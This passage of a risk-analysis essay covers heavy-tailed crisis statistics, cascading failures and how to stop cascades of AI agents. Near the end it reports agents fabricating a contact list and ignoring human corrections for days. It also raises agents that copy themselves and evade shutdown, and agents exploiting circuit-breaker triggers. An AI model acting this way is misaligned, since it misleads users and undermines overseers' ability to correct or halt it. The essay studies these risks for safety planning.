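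Other evidence had pointed to a larger wave. IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) notes that Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although earthquakes at least that strong had struck similar plate boundaries elsewhere within a few decades. TEPCO raised its estimate to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres in 2002. In 2008 it ran a trial calculation based on a government research body's view that a large earthquake could strike anywhere along the offshore trench, and the result was close to the flood levels of 2011. TEPCO considered the assumptions hypothetical, asked for further study, and had added no protection against such a wave when the 2011 tsunami struck. Both the earthquakes elsewhere and the physical model had given better warning than the worst event on the local record.

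### The chance of a new record

If crises are independent of one another and their sizes all come from one unchanging distribution, the next crisis is as likely to be the largest as any of the *n* before it, so it has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of beating the record. Likewise, the largest of *n* past and *m* future crises is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence, so the chance of at least one new record among the next *m* is *m*/(*n* + *m*).

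After 50 crises, the next one has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of being the worst yet. The chance that at least one of the next 50 will be worse than all of the first 50 is 50/100, or 50%. The same calculation can be applied to the highest wave each year at a power station. If a tide gauge has run for 20 years and the station will run for 40, there is a 40/60, or 67%, chance that a wave during the station's life will be higher than any the gauge has measured.

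The physicist Joachim Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that the rule holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so it applies to both deaths and lost output as long as ties are negligible. But the rule does not account for the size of the record. Someone who knows that the worst crisis was ten times as bad as the second worst could reasonably give the next crisis less than a 2% chance of setting a new record.

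Records can also stand for a very long time without being limits. The chance that a record from *n* crises survives another *m* is *n*/(*n* + *m*). A record from 50 crises has a 50% chance of being broken within the next 50, but a 5% chance of surviving the next 950. The chance of survival falls so slowly as *m* grows that the average wait for a new record is infinite. Centuries without a crisis worse than the Black Death are therefore weak evidence that a worse one is impossible.

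### How far a new record can overshoot

The record rule gives the chance of a worse crisis but not how much worse it would be. That depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly crises become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are far more common than in a normal distribution. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds a size *x* is proportional to *x*⁻ᵃ above some minimum size, and a lower exponent *a* means a heavier tail.

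If *M* is the old record, a loss that exceeds it is at least *k* times as large with probability (*kM*)⁻ᵃ ÷ *M*⁻ᵃ = *k*⁻ᵃ. If *a* is 1, half of record-breaking losses are at least twice as large as the old record and a tenth are at least ten times as large. If *a* is 3, one in eight is at least twice as large and one in a thousand is at least ten times as large.

Combining this with the record rule gives the chance that at least one of the next *m* crises will be at least *k* times as bad as the record. Only a fraction *k*⁻ᵃ of the crises that beat the record would be that bad, so *mk*⁻ᵃ replaces *m* in the rule, and the chance is approximately *mk*⁻ᵃ ÷ (*n* + *mk*⁻ᵃ). The table shows the results for 50 past crises (*n*) and 50 future crises (*m*).

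| Size compared with the old record | Share of record-breaking crises, *a* = 1 | Share of record-breaking crises, *a* = 3 | Chance in the next 50 crises, *a* = 1 | Chance in the next 50 crises, *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new record | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| At least 2 times | 50% | 12.5% | 33% | 11% |
| At least 10 times | 10% | 0.1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| At least 100 times | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.0001% |

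An assessor can also start from an acceptable risk and work out the safety margin. A bound must be 2.7 times the record if *a* is 3, or 19 times if *a* is 1, to have at most a 5% chance of being exceeded over the next 50 crises. The upper-bound argument works only if this margin is small, so it depends heavily on *a*. Steinhardt's finding that catastrophes ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common corresponds to an *a* of 1.

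A power law for deaths can't hold indefinitely, though, because deaths can't exceed the population. The Black Death killed about a sixth of humanity, so no event can be more than about six times as deadly in proportion to population. The tail has to end somewhere below that point, but it is hard to find where it starts to thin.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data. One of its main results is that, above a high enough threshold, the tails of most distributions resemble one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. In this family, the chance that an event exceeds the threshold by more than *y*, given that it exceeds it at all, is (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*). Here *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) sets the shape of the tail:

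- If *ξ* is positive, the tail approaches a power law with exponent 1/*ξ*.
- If *ξ* is zero, the tail is exponential. The number of larger events might halve with every extra 100 units of size, for example, whereas under a power law it might halve with every doubling.
- If *ξ* is negative, there is a maximum size, at *σ*/|*ξ*| above the threshold.

The researcher therefore uses the data to help determine how heavy the tail is, rather than assuming a power law from the start. In GiveWell's *Geomagnetic storms* (2015), David Roodman showed how much this can matter. Geomagnetic storms are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that follow eruptions on the sun, and they can damage power grids. Roodman wanted to know how often to expect one as strong as the Carrington event of 1859, which he put at 850 nanotesla (a unit of magnetic field strength).

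He counted 373 storms above 100 nanotesla between 1957 and 2014. The strongest, at 589 nanotesla, blacked out Québec in 1989. He fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the storms above 150 nanotesla and estimated a 0.33% chance per decade of a storm as strong as the Carrington event, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0% to 4.0%. A pure power law fitted to nearly the same data gave 17.6% per decade, with an interval of 11.8% to 27.7%. The choice of curve changed the estimated probability about fiftyfold, even though the Carrington event was only 44% stronger than the 1989 storm.

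Roodman preferred the lower estimate because the strongest storms were rarer than the power law predicted, and because neither solar physics nor statistical theory requires a power law. But his data began in 1957, so they excluded the Carrington event. He noted that his central estimate implied only a 6.6% chance of a Carrington-sized storm in 20 decades. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that one such storm in about 20 decades suggests a rate of 5% per decade, which is outside Roodman's interval. Ord's best guess was also about 5%. Roodman agreed that more could be done to combine the two kinds of evidence.

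Ord's objection is a good one, because precise measurements of 373 mostly moderate storms may be less informative about extreme storms than a rough estimate of just one. Anyone assessing systemic crises faces the same choice, since the economic data are most precise for recent, mild crises, while death tolls for the worst, such as famines, are rough.

### Barro and Jin on economic disasters

*On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Jin, 2011) has the best data on extreme economic losses. It uses annual figures for consumption per person in 24 countries and GDP per person in 36, from as early as 1870 through 2006. The paper counts every peak-to-trough fall of at least 9.5%, which gives 99 consumption disasters and 157 GDP disasters. The average fall was just over 20% and took about three and a half years. Countries not already in a disaster entered one in about 3.8%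 of years.

A power law has no upper limit, but output can't fall by more than 100%. Barro and Jin therefore fitted the power law to the ratio of normal output to output in the disaster, *z* = 1/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the fraction of output lost. A 50% fall gives a *z* of 2, an 80% fall gives 5, and *z* grows without limit as *b* approaches 100%. The overshoot formula applies to *z*, so doubling the *z* of a 50% fall gives a fall of 75%, not 100%.

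A single power law underestimated the number of large disasters. Barro and Jin got a better fit by joining two power laws, one for moderate disasters and one for severe ones. For severe disasters, the exponent was 4.16 for consumption (95% confidence interval 2.66 to 6.14) and 3.53 for GDP (2.39 to 6.07). These exponents imply fairly thin tails, but the estimates are based on only 22 consumption disasters and 21 GDP disasters.

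The tail remains uncertain, as extrapolating to an 80% fall in GDP shows. With the exponent of 3.53, a country should expect such a fall about once in 16,000 years, but the exponent's confidence interval gives a range from once in 4,000 years to once in 370,000. The single power law, which fits the severe disasters worse, gives once in 820,000 years.

The blog post *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks* makes a version of the upper-bound argument using an earlier edition of the study, which put the exponent near 5. It argues that economic downturns don't have long tails and are therefore not existential concerns. The fitted curve gives this conclusion some support, since even with the exponent of 3.53, it puts the chance of a country's GDP falling by 99% at only about 1 in 640 million per year.

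Barro and Jin warn against relying on such figures. They imagine a separate kind of "super disaster" with a much heavier tail and a probability of 0.01% a year. At that rate, 4,653 annual observations of GDP would have a 63% chance of including none. The data are therefore compatible with a disaster whose probability is tens of thousands of times the fitted probability of a 99% fall. The data also leave out some of the largest disasters, such as Russia's, where GDP fell by 62% between 1913 and 1921 according to a later reconstruction. Barro and Jin argue that a few missing cases would barely change the exponent, but this may be true only if the missing disasters came from the same distribution as the others.

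### The dispute over conflict deaths

The best-known dispute about extrapolating a death toll concerns wars, although most wars are not emergent failures. On one side, Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. A generalised Pareto fit gave a shape parameter *ξ* of about 1.5, or a tail exponent of about 0.67. A distribution with a tail exponent of 1 or less has an infinite mean, which is impossible for war deaths because a war cannot kill more people than are alive.

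Their solution keeps the heavy tail but caps deaths at the world's population. Let *L* be the smallest death toll they count, *H* the world's population and *Y* the deaths in a conflict. They convert *Y* into *Z* = *L* − *H* log((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)). For ordinary wars *Z* is almost equal to *Y*, but it goes to infinity as *Y* approaches *H*. They fit an unbounded tail to *Z* and convert the results back into deaths.

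In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb estimate that 1% of conflicts would kill at least 27 million people and 0.1% would kill at least 801 million. The 0.1% figure is 11 times their estimate for the Second World War, the deadliest conflict in their data, and it rises to 4.75 billion when they scale past death tolls to today's population. They also find that the true average death toll is well above the average of the recorded conflicts, because a sample usually misses the rare events that contribute most to the average.

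On the other side, Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, analysed the share of humanity that died in conflicts in each year from 1400 to 2000. The worst year came to about 1%. He fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years and extended each one to 100%. The results for the yearly probability of extinction covered almost the whole range of possible views:

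| Fit | Yearly probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Median of the 111 types | 0 |
| Power law, worst 32 years | 0.0000000009% |
| Power law, worst 48% of years | About 0.01% |
| Generalised Pareto, worst 10% of years | 0.035% |
| 95th percentile of the 111 types | About 5% |

Grilo rejects the 5% figure because at that rate humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. He puts most weight on the power law fitted to the worst 32 years, and concludes that the risk is astronomically low unless there is extraordinary evidence to the contrary. He does not think better weapons are enough evidence, because weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000.

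Part of the disagreement comes from the units. Grilo counts deaths per year, which splits a long war into many smaller events, while Cirillo and Taleb count deaths per conflict. Cirillo and Taleb also fit their tail to almost 60% of conflicts, whereas Grilo uses about 5% of years. By Grilo's calculations, switching from the worst 48% of years to the worst 32 years lowers the estimated risk by a factor of more than ten million.

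The deeper disagreement is over why both sides find fewer extreme events than a straight power law would predict. Cirillo and Taleb attribute this to the small number of such events in any sample. Grilo thinks the tail really does thin, which he expects because deaths can't exceed the population. They could both be partly right. As Cirillo and Taleb point out, a tail with a distant limit looks almost the same as one without a limit until events approach that limit. No recorded conflict has killed more than 19% of humanity, so the data can't show the tail's shape near 100%.

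Grilo is right to prefer the most extreme years, since moderate wars are a poor guide to catastrophic ones. But 32 years in which at most 1% of people died can't support a probability of 9 in a trillion for an event a hundred times as large. Suppose he is 99% sure of the fit that gives this figure and assigns the other 1% to the generalised Pareto fit, which gives 0.035%. The overall risk is then at least 1% × 0.035%, or about 1 in 290,000 per year, almost all of it from the generalised Pareto fit. That is roughly 390,000 times his figure.

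Cirillo and Taleb's figure of 4.75 billion is also uncertain because it depends on scaling up ancient death tolls, some of which may be badly wrong. They say the usual figure of 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high, because the census count may have fallen when the officials who ran it scattered. Their tests suggest that such errors hardly change the tail exponent, so their case that the tail is too heavy to dismiss is more secure than any particular death toll.

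### What the methods assume

All these methods assume that the process generating crises doesn't change. Krug works out what happens to the record rule if that process changes. If crises become more frequent, records fall sooner, because the rule depends on the number of crises, not the number of years. If the last half-century had 50 crises and the next has 200, the chance that the next one sets a new record is 200/250, or 80%, compared with 50% if it also had 50 crises. Crises can also become more variable in size. If the scale of a power-law distribution grows in proportion to the number of crises so far, the next crisis is 1 + *a* times as likely to set a record. After 50 crises, that chance would be about 4% instead of 2% if *a* is 1, and about 8% if *a* is 3. AI agents could make crises both more frequent and more variable in size.

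The record rule also provides a rough test for such changes. The expected number of records in *n* crises, counting the first, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*n*. For 50 crises, it is about 4.5. A list with 12 records would be strong evidence that crises were getting worse, or that the older part of the list was incomplete. But the test uses only past crises, so it can't detect a change that has just begun.

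Past crises are also unlikely to be independent. Barro and Jin's 157 GDP disasters include many that happened together during the world wars and the Great Depression. If 50 crises came in ten independent waves, the next wave would have a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of containing a new record. Someone who treated all 50 as independent would put the chance for the next crisis at about 2%.

If the assumptions hold, the methods support a probabilistic bound. They can't support a hard one, even when the best-fitting curve has a maximum, because that maximum is only an estimate and the next event could exceed it. For example, Roodman estimated the confidence interval in his storm analysis by drawing random samples from the 67 strongest storms, with repeats allowed, and fitting a curve to each sample. About 37% of such samples leave out any given storm, and a curve fitted without the 1989 storm could easily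 have a maximum below that storm's strength. His interval for the chance of a storm that strong therefore included zero, even though one had already happened. He acknowledged that this was an imperfection of the method.

An assessor who is unsure of the exponent should set a higher bound to allow for that uncertainty. If exponents of 1 and 3 seem equally likely, a bound with a 5% chance of being exceeded over the next 50 crises has to be about nine times the record, and nearly all of that 5% comes from the possibility that the exponent is 1.

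## What stopped past cascades, and whether it would stop AI agents

The size of past cascades depended on what stopped them, and some of those mechanisms may not work on AI agents. How far a new crisis could exceed past ones depends on what would stop it.

### The branching model

If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, one failure leads to an average of *R* failures in the next round, *R*² in the round after that, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the rounds shrink, and the expected total is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*). That is 5 failures if *R* is 0.8 and 20 if it is 0.95, so raising *R* by less than a fifth quadruples the average cascade.

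The probability of a very large cascade rises even faster. If the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent chance events, the probability that a cascade exceeds 100 failures rises about thirtyfold, from 0.14% to 4%. When *R* is exactly 1, cascade sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, an even heavier tail than the one Cirillo and Taleb found for wars.

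When *R* is above 1, a cascade may still die out early by chance. Otherwise it grows until it runs short of things that can fail. The table assumes that failures can spread between any two members of a large population and that each member fails at most once.

| *R* | Average total from one failure | Chance that the cascade runs away | Share of the population that fails if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
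| 0.8 | 5 | None | – |
| 0.95 | 20 | None | – |
| 1.1 | Depends on population | 18% | 18% |
| 1.5 | Depends on population | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | Depends on population | 80% | 80% |

(The last two columns match because both are the solution *z* of *z* = 1 − *e*^(−*Rz*).)

When *R*, the average number of other agents that one failure directly causes to fail, is below 1, the average cascade is the same size among a thousand agents as among a billion, but above 1 it grows in proportion to the population. In a population of a million agents with an *R* of 1.5, one failure has a 58% chance of leading to about 583,000 failures. Past cascades with *R* below 1 are therefore little help in estimating the size of a cascade with *R* above 1.

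In power grids, *R* has usually stayed well below 1. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) found that each power-line outage caused 0.28 more on average. Even so, cascading raised the share of events with more than five lines out from 0.2% to 2.7%. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) also assumes *R* is below 1 for blackouts, which means outages always die out eventually. It notes that the model leaves out the grid's layout and the operators' response, so *R* summarizes what happened and is not a property of the equipment.

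### What ended past cascades

Some cascades stopped because nothing was left to sustain them. In 1846 measles infected about 6,000 of the 7,800 people on the Faroe Islands, then disappeared because hardly anyone was left to catch it. Elderly people who had caught it in the previous epidemic in 1781 were immune. Forced selling can end the same way. When the investment firm Archegos could not repay its lenders in March 2021, banks sold the shares they held for its trades and lost more than $10 billion, but the selling stopped once those shares were gone.

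A cascade can also destroy a system before it stops on its own. *The next financial crisis could spiral into mutual destruction* (Brunnermeier and Landau, 2026) describes how heavily indebted investors had to sell government bonds in the United States in March 2020 and in Britain in autumn 2022. Each sale pushed prices down and forced more sales, and markets recovered only after central banks intervened on a large scale.

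Gaps in a network can contain a cascade. On 4 November 2006 a German company switched off a power line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass. About half an hour later other lines overloaded and disconnected, and within seconds the European grid split into three disconnected parts. More than 15 million households lost power, but no part collapsed completely, because equipment in the west automatically cut off enough customers to bring demand down to the remaining supply. Operators reconnected the three parts within 40 minutes.

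Slow travel can stop a disease from spreading between places. Ships from Britain to Australia took months, long enough for measles to run out of passengers to infect. Sydney had no recorded measles epidemic until 1834, 46 years after the colony began. In 1875 a ship carried measles from Sydney to Fiji in about three weeks, and the disease killed perhaps a quarter of Fiji's population.

Markets also used to stop every night. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, and trading did not resume for more than 17 hours. The pause helped because the Federal Reserve used it to prepare a promise of cash for the financial system, which it announced before the market opened. Closing an exchange does not by itself make shares more attractive the next morning.

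Finally, falling prices attract bargain buyers, who usually end a crash unless they also become afraid to buy or run out of money. In the 2010 flash crash, buyers withdrew and then returned to stop the fall, all within minutes.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American shares had been falling since the morning, partly because of fears about Greek government debt. By 2 p.m. the Dow was down about 1.5%, according to testimony by the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The fullest account of the next hour is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) released on 30 September 2010.

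The crash began in E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. Offers to buy them had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

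High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, were among the first buyers. At about 2:41 they began selling heavily, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, and the price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

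At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, because the next trades would have moved the price by more than 6 index points. Traders could still place and cancel orders. The CFTC's chairman explained that such a pause is meant to let new orders restore the balance between buyers and sellers. The price steadied when trading resumed and then rose. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51 as the market rose. Buyers had therefore returned and the crash had ended with more than half of the original sale still to come.

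Individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms' systems had automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, which left almost no offers to buy some shares. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Some were at a penny or less, and others were at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m.

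Pausing one market did not protect the others. CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, says that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture, orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Within two minutes, Procter & Gamble fell to $39.37 and Accenture to one cent, while E-Minis were already rising.

CME Group (2010) also disputes the emphasis on the fund's sale, which made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of volume during the sale. This is a reasonable defence of the fund, but it makes the crash a more worrying precedent, since a small trigger is enough to start a cascade when *R* is high. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing thousands of E-Mini orders that he planned to cancel (Encyclopedia.pub). If those orders mattered much, the crash was partly the result of manipulation,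 but they would not explain why the programs amplified it.

### Which mechanisms would work on agents

Engineers designed the trading pause and the automatic power cuts to stop cascades, but other protections were unplanned. Long sea voyages happened to stop measles, and exchanges closed at night because people went home. Unplanned protections are easy to lose by accident, because nobody is responsible for maintaining them and removing them looks like an improvement.

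Automation weakens physical limits less than it weakens the other things that stopped past cascades. A grain ship crosses the ocean no faster when an AI agent charters it, and separate power grids stay separate. But agents can reprice the grain or cancel the contract while the ship is at sea. Slow transport also delays relief, so it helps less in a famine than in an epidemic.

Fuel exhaustion is less dependable. An agent that has spent all its money can't keep buying, but an agent that recovers from an error may be just as likely to make it again, unlike someone who has had measles. In the branching model, if agents return to service with no immunity, a cascade that takes hold settles at a steady level instead of running out of fuel. With an *R* of 1.5, a third of the agents (1 − 1/*R*) are failing at any one time until something else changes.

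*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a small case from mid-2025. Four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. People repeatedly told the agents that it did not, but they searched for it over four days, for more than eight hours each, until a person ended the search. The models are old and the harm was trivial, but the file led the agents back to the error after each correction.

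Gaps between networks may also close. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can add new tools and channels while they work, so a map of their connections can be out of date within a day. They also note that no single operator can halt a cascade that crosses platforms. Suppose that each failure causes 0.7 more on its own platform and 0.4 on a competitor's. An operator looking only at its own platform would calculate an *R* of 0.7 and expect cascades to die out after about three failures. Across both platforms *R* is 1.1, so a cascade could keep growing.

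Of the things that stopped past cascades, bargain buyers and overnight lulls depended most on who took part. Buyers returned in 2010 because some of them valued the shares differently from the sellers and had money to spend. Brunnermeier and Landau warn that institutions relying on the same AI models and data would react alike just when differing reactions would help the market most. Agents also don't need to stop at night, and some markets, such as those for cryptocurrencies, already trade around the clock.

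### Limits on money, speed and computing

People can replace some of the lost mechanisms. Spending limits are the closest substitute for fuel that runs out. If 10,000 agents may each spend $1,000 a day, and each shares that allowance with every sub-agent it starts, together they can spend at most $10 million a day. If every sub-agent instead gets its own $1,000, and each agent can start ten sub-agents that can each start ten more, the maximum is 10,000 × 111 × $1,000, or $1.11 billion a day. Even a shared allowance limits only spending, not harm, because deleting a hospital's records costs almost nothing.

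Computing power is finite too, but agents can get more of it without deliberately seeking it. Many companies use cloud software that rents extra servers when traffic rises, even if the traffic comes from thousands of agents repeating a failed request. Reid and colleagues recommend capping the number of sub-agents, how often agents call other software and the resources they use, and setting time limits after which agents shut down. They think the deploying company's controls may not be enough in the extreme case of agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The world's total supply of computing power is so large that it limits agents only weakly unless somebody enforces the caps from outside.

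For AI agents, the equivalents of slow travel and closed markets are rate limits and compulsory delays. A delay lowers *R* only if people or monitoring systems catch failures in the meantime. Suppose monitors catch half of the remaining failures every hour, and that *R* would be 1.5 without them. If each failure takes an hour to cause others, *R* falls to 0.75 and the average cascade ends after four failures, but if it takes a second, *R* barely changes. A delay of slightly over 35 minutes would bring *R* below 1. A delay that long might be acceptable for approving loans, but it would make agents useless for balancing a power grid.

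Circuit breakers are harder to design than their success in 2010 suggests. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in four days, as investors rushed to sell before it took effect, and regulators then suspended it. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the trigger conditions from agents to stop them from exploiting the triggers. This might prevent such a rush, though agents could learn the triggers from experience.

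### Switching the agents off

To stop a run, a bank has to pay or persuade its depositors, but the owner of an AI agent can switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the objection that AI poses little existential risk because people could shut down malfunctioning agents. It finds that arguments to the contrary need substantial further assumptions and evidence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutdown relatively straightforward as long as the systems are confined to data centres. The objection is especially strong for emergent failures, which can occur without any agent resisting shutdown.

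But stopping agents takes more than the technical means to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a simple off switch assumes people notice the danger in time, the danger is confined to components they can reach, and stopping it doesn't create a greater hazard. An emergent failure may involve agents that belong to hundreds of companies, each of which sees only its own agents and finds them behaving normally. Stopping an agent can also leave its sub-agents running unless the shutdown extends to them. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have after halting a whole platform.

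Dependence on agents could be the greater hazard. After CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed its computers, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at around $500 million. A company whose agents do work its staff no longer know how to do could face a longer interruption. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes a similar point from research on shutdown, that the surrounding infrastructure must be able to handle the move to a safe state.

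A company may also keep its agents running when everyone else would be better off if it stopped them. Suppose a supermarket chain would lose $50 million by switching off the agents that order its stock. If it leaves them on, there is a 20% chance of a cascade that does $1 billion of harm, a tenth of which would fall on the chain. Switching them off would save the chain $20 million on average, which is less than the $50 million it would lose, so it leaves them on even though the average harm to society as a whole is $200 million. The chain has even less reason to act if its competitors' agents could keep the cascade going anyway.

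In March 1933 President Roosevelt halted a bank run by closing every bank in the United States for a week. People managed with the cash they had, credit from shopkeepers and improvised local currencies, and depositors brought back much of their cash when the banks reopened. Switching off AI agents offers similar protection only where people can do without them for as long as the repair takes. If a food distributor can take orders by hand for two days but needs five to make its agents safe, it must choose between restarting them too early and leaving shops empty for three days.

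## How human adaptation limited past crises

Many cascades slowed before anyone switched anything off, because people noticed that something was going wrong and changed what they were doing without being told to. Nobody has to design this human error-correction. If a navigation app sends hundreds of cars down a flooded road, the first driver can see the water, ignore the app, turn round and warn the drivers behind, even if the app's developers never thought about floods.

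In the branching model, every driver who turns round lowers *R*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Drivers can do this only if they can see the harm, are free to ignore the app and have another route. A delivery robot that had to follow the app might drive into the water, and so might every robot behind it.

### Voluntary distancing in 2020

The best-measured case comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans largely stopped visiting shops and restaurants. Many states and counties ordered people to stay at home at about the same time, so it was unclear whether people were obeying the law or protecting themselves. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used mobile phone records of visits to 2.25 million businesses to separate the two effects. They compared businesses in the same commuting zone, an area where people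 live and work, but in jurisdictions with different policies. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never were.

Customer visits to businesses fell by about 60% between the start of March and mid-April 2020. In a comparison across borders, stay-at-home orders accounted for only about 7 of those 60 percentage points, because visits also fell sharply where there was no order. A simple before-and-after comparison suggests a much larger effect, with the orders cutting visits by half. But visits began to fall before most orders took effect, and fell further in counties with more COVID deaths. Customers also moved from crowded shops to quieter ones in the same industry. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

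The method could understate the effect of the orders. If an order in Illinois frightened people in Iowa, visits would fall on both sides of the border and the comparison would not capture that effect. Goolsbee and Syverson cite a study that attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, though it couldn't rule out that employment had started falling before the policies took effect. But even if the orders accounted for 20 points instead of 7, two thirds of the fall in visits would still have been voluntary.

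The orders could still have been important despite their small share of the fall in visits. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect 2.4 others, and that infections fall in proportion to visits. A voluntary fall of 53% lowers *R* to 1.13, at which an outbreak that takes hold still infects about a fifth of the population. A further fall of 7 percentage points due to the orders lowers *R* to 0.96, and outbreaks die out.

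Distancing was also expensive. Visits to theatres fell by 99%, so in protecting themselves from one cascade, people started another among businesses that lost their customers. Human error-correction can therefore reduce deaths while increasing lost output, which is another reason to bound the two separately. Distancing also relied on a visible warning, since people could follow the number of deaths in their own county. Grain prices in Wollo hardly moved during the famine, so people elsewhere had much less to react to.

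### Food plots and improvised rescues

Russians had to adapt for much longer in the 1990s. *The Myth of the Urban Peasant* (Clarke, Varshavskaya et al., 2000) reports that the average household's money income fell by two thirds between 1990 and the end of 1998. In a survey of more than 2,000 people in autumn 1998, 55% were growing about half or more of their own food. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1999) reports that 57% had borrowed money in the previous six months and 52% had accepted help from family or friends. Barter was less common than many people assumed. Of those in work, 27% had received goods instead of wages, half of them only once or twice.

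Clarke and colleagues doubt that the food plots rescued the poor. In official household budget data, urban families grew only 8% of their food by value in 1998, compared with 40% in the countryside. Both sets of figures could be roughly right if people grew most of their potatoes, which are bulky but cheap, and bought nearly everything else. Urban households with low money incomes were the least likely to grow food, and owning a car was one of the best predictors of having a plot. Households that grew food spent as much on food as those that didn't. The plots may have helped more outside the cities, since a small survey discussed by the UN's food agency, FAO, found that food shortages were worst in large cities.

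Overestimating how well people can adapt may do harm. Under a World Bank loan announced in 1997, the Russian government piloted welfare schemes that treated access to land as a reason to refuse help. An assessor who lowers a bound on harm because they expect people to adapt should check whether those most at risk have the means to do so.

Research on sudden disasters is more encouraging. *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008), by the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, reviews more than half a century of studies. Early researchers found little evidence that people in disasters panic, loot, wait passively for help or abandon their jobs. Scientific American's *There Goes Hurricane Florence; Here Come the Disaster Myths* adds that informal groups of survivors often rescue more people than official teams do.

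After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, news reports described widespread looting. The sociologist Kathleen Tierney and her colleagues concluded that much of it was people acting together to survive, according to another article in Scientific American. Shops' payment systems had stopped working and no rescuers were in sight, so people took food for their families and neighbours. They broke the rule that food must be paid for because it had stopped making sense, whereas in Bengal the state had enforced it. A shop assistant can decide to hand out bread when the card reader fails, but an AI agent that is allowed to release food only after payment needs somebody to change its instructions.

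Everyone can see a hurricane's flooding, which makes it easier for people to correct what goes wrong. A failure among trading agents might appear only as slightly odd prices until people could no longer afford food.

### When adaptation makes a crisis worse

People also join bank runs, hoard food and sell shares because others are selling. In March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*). The withdrawals made sense for each depositor but together helped destroy the bank.

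This doesn't contradict the research on disasters, because depositors who run are not necessarily panicking. Whether self-protection limits a crisis depends on how it affects other people. Staying at home during an epidemic makes the neighbours safer and lowers *R*, whereas withdrawing savings from a weak bank makes the other depositors less safe and raises *R*. The Bengali families who bought rice early likewise made those who bought it by the day less safe. Replacing people with AI agents could therefore make some systems more stable, if the agents are less inclined to run or follow the crowd.

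Some experiments suggest that language models are less prone than human traders to follow the crowd. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) took an experiment previously run on 32 finance professionals and repeated it with four language models, all now old. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see earlier trades. The models acted on their own information in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models set their own information aside because of others' trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases the models traded against the crowd. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models kept prices close to an asset's fundamental value, which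 is the worth of its future income.

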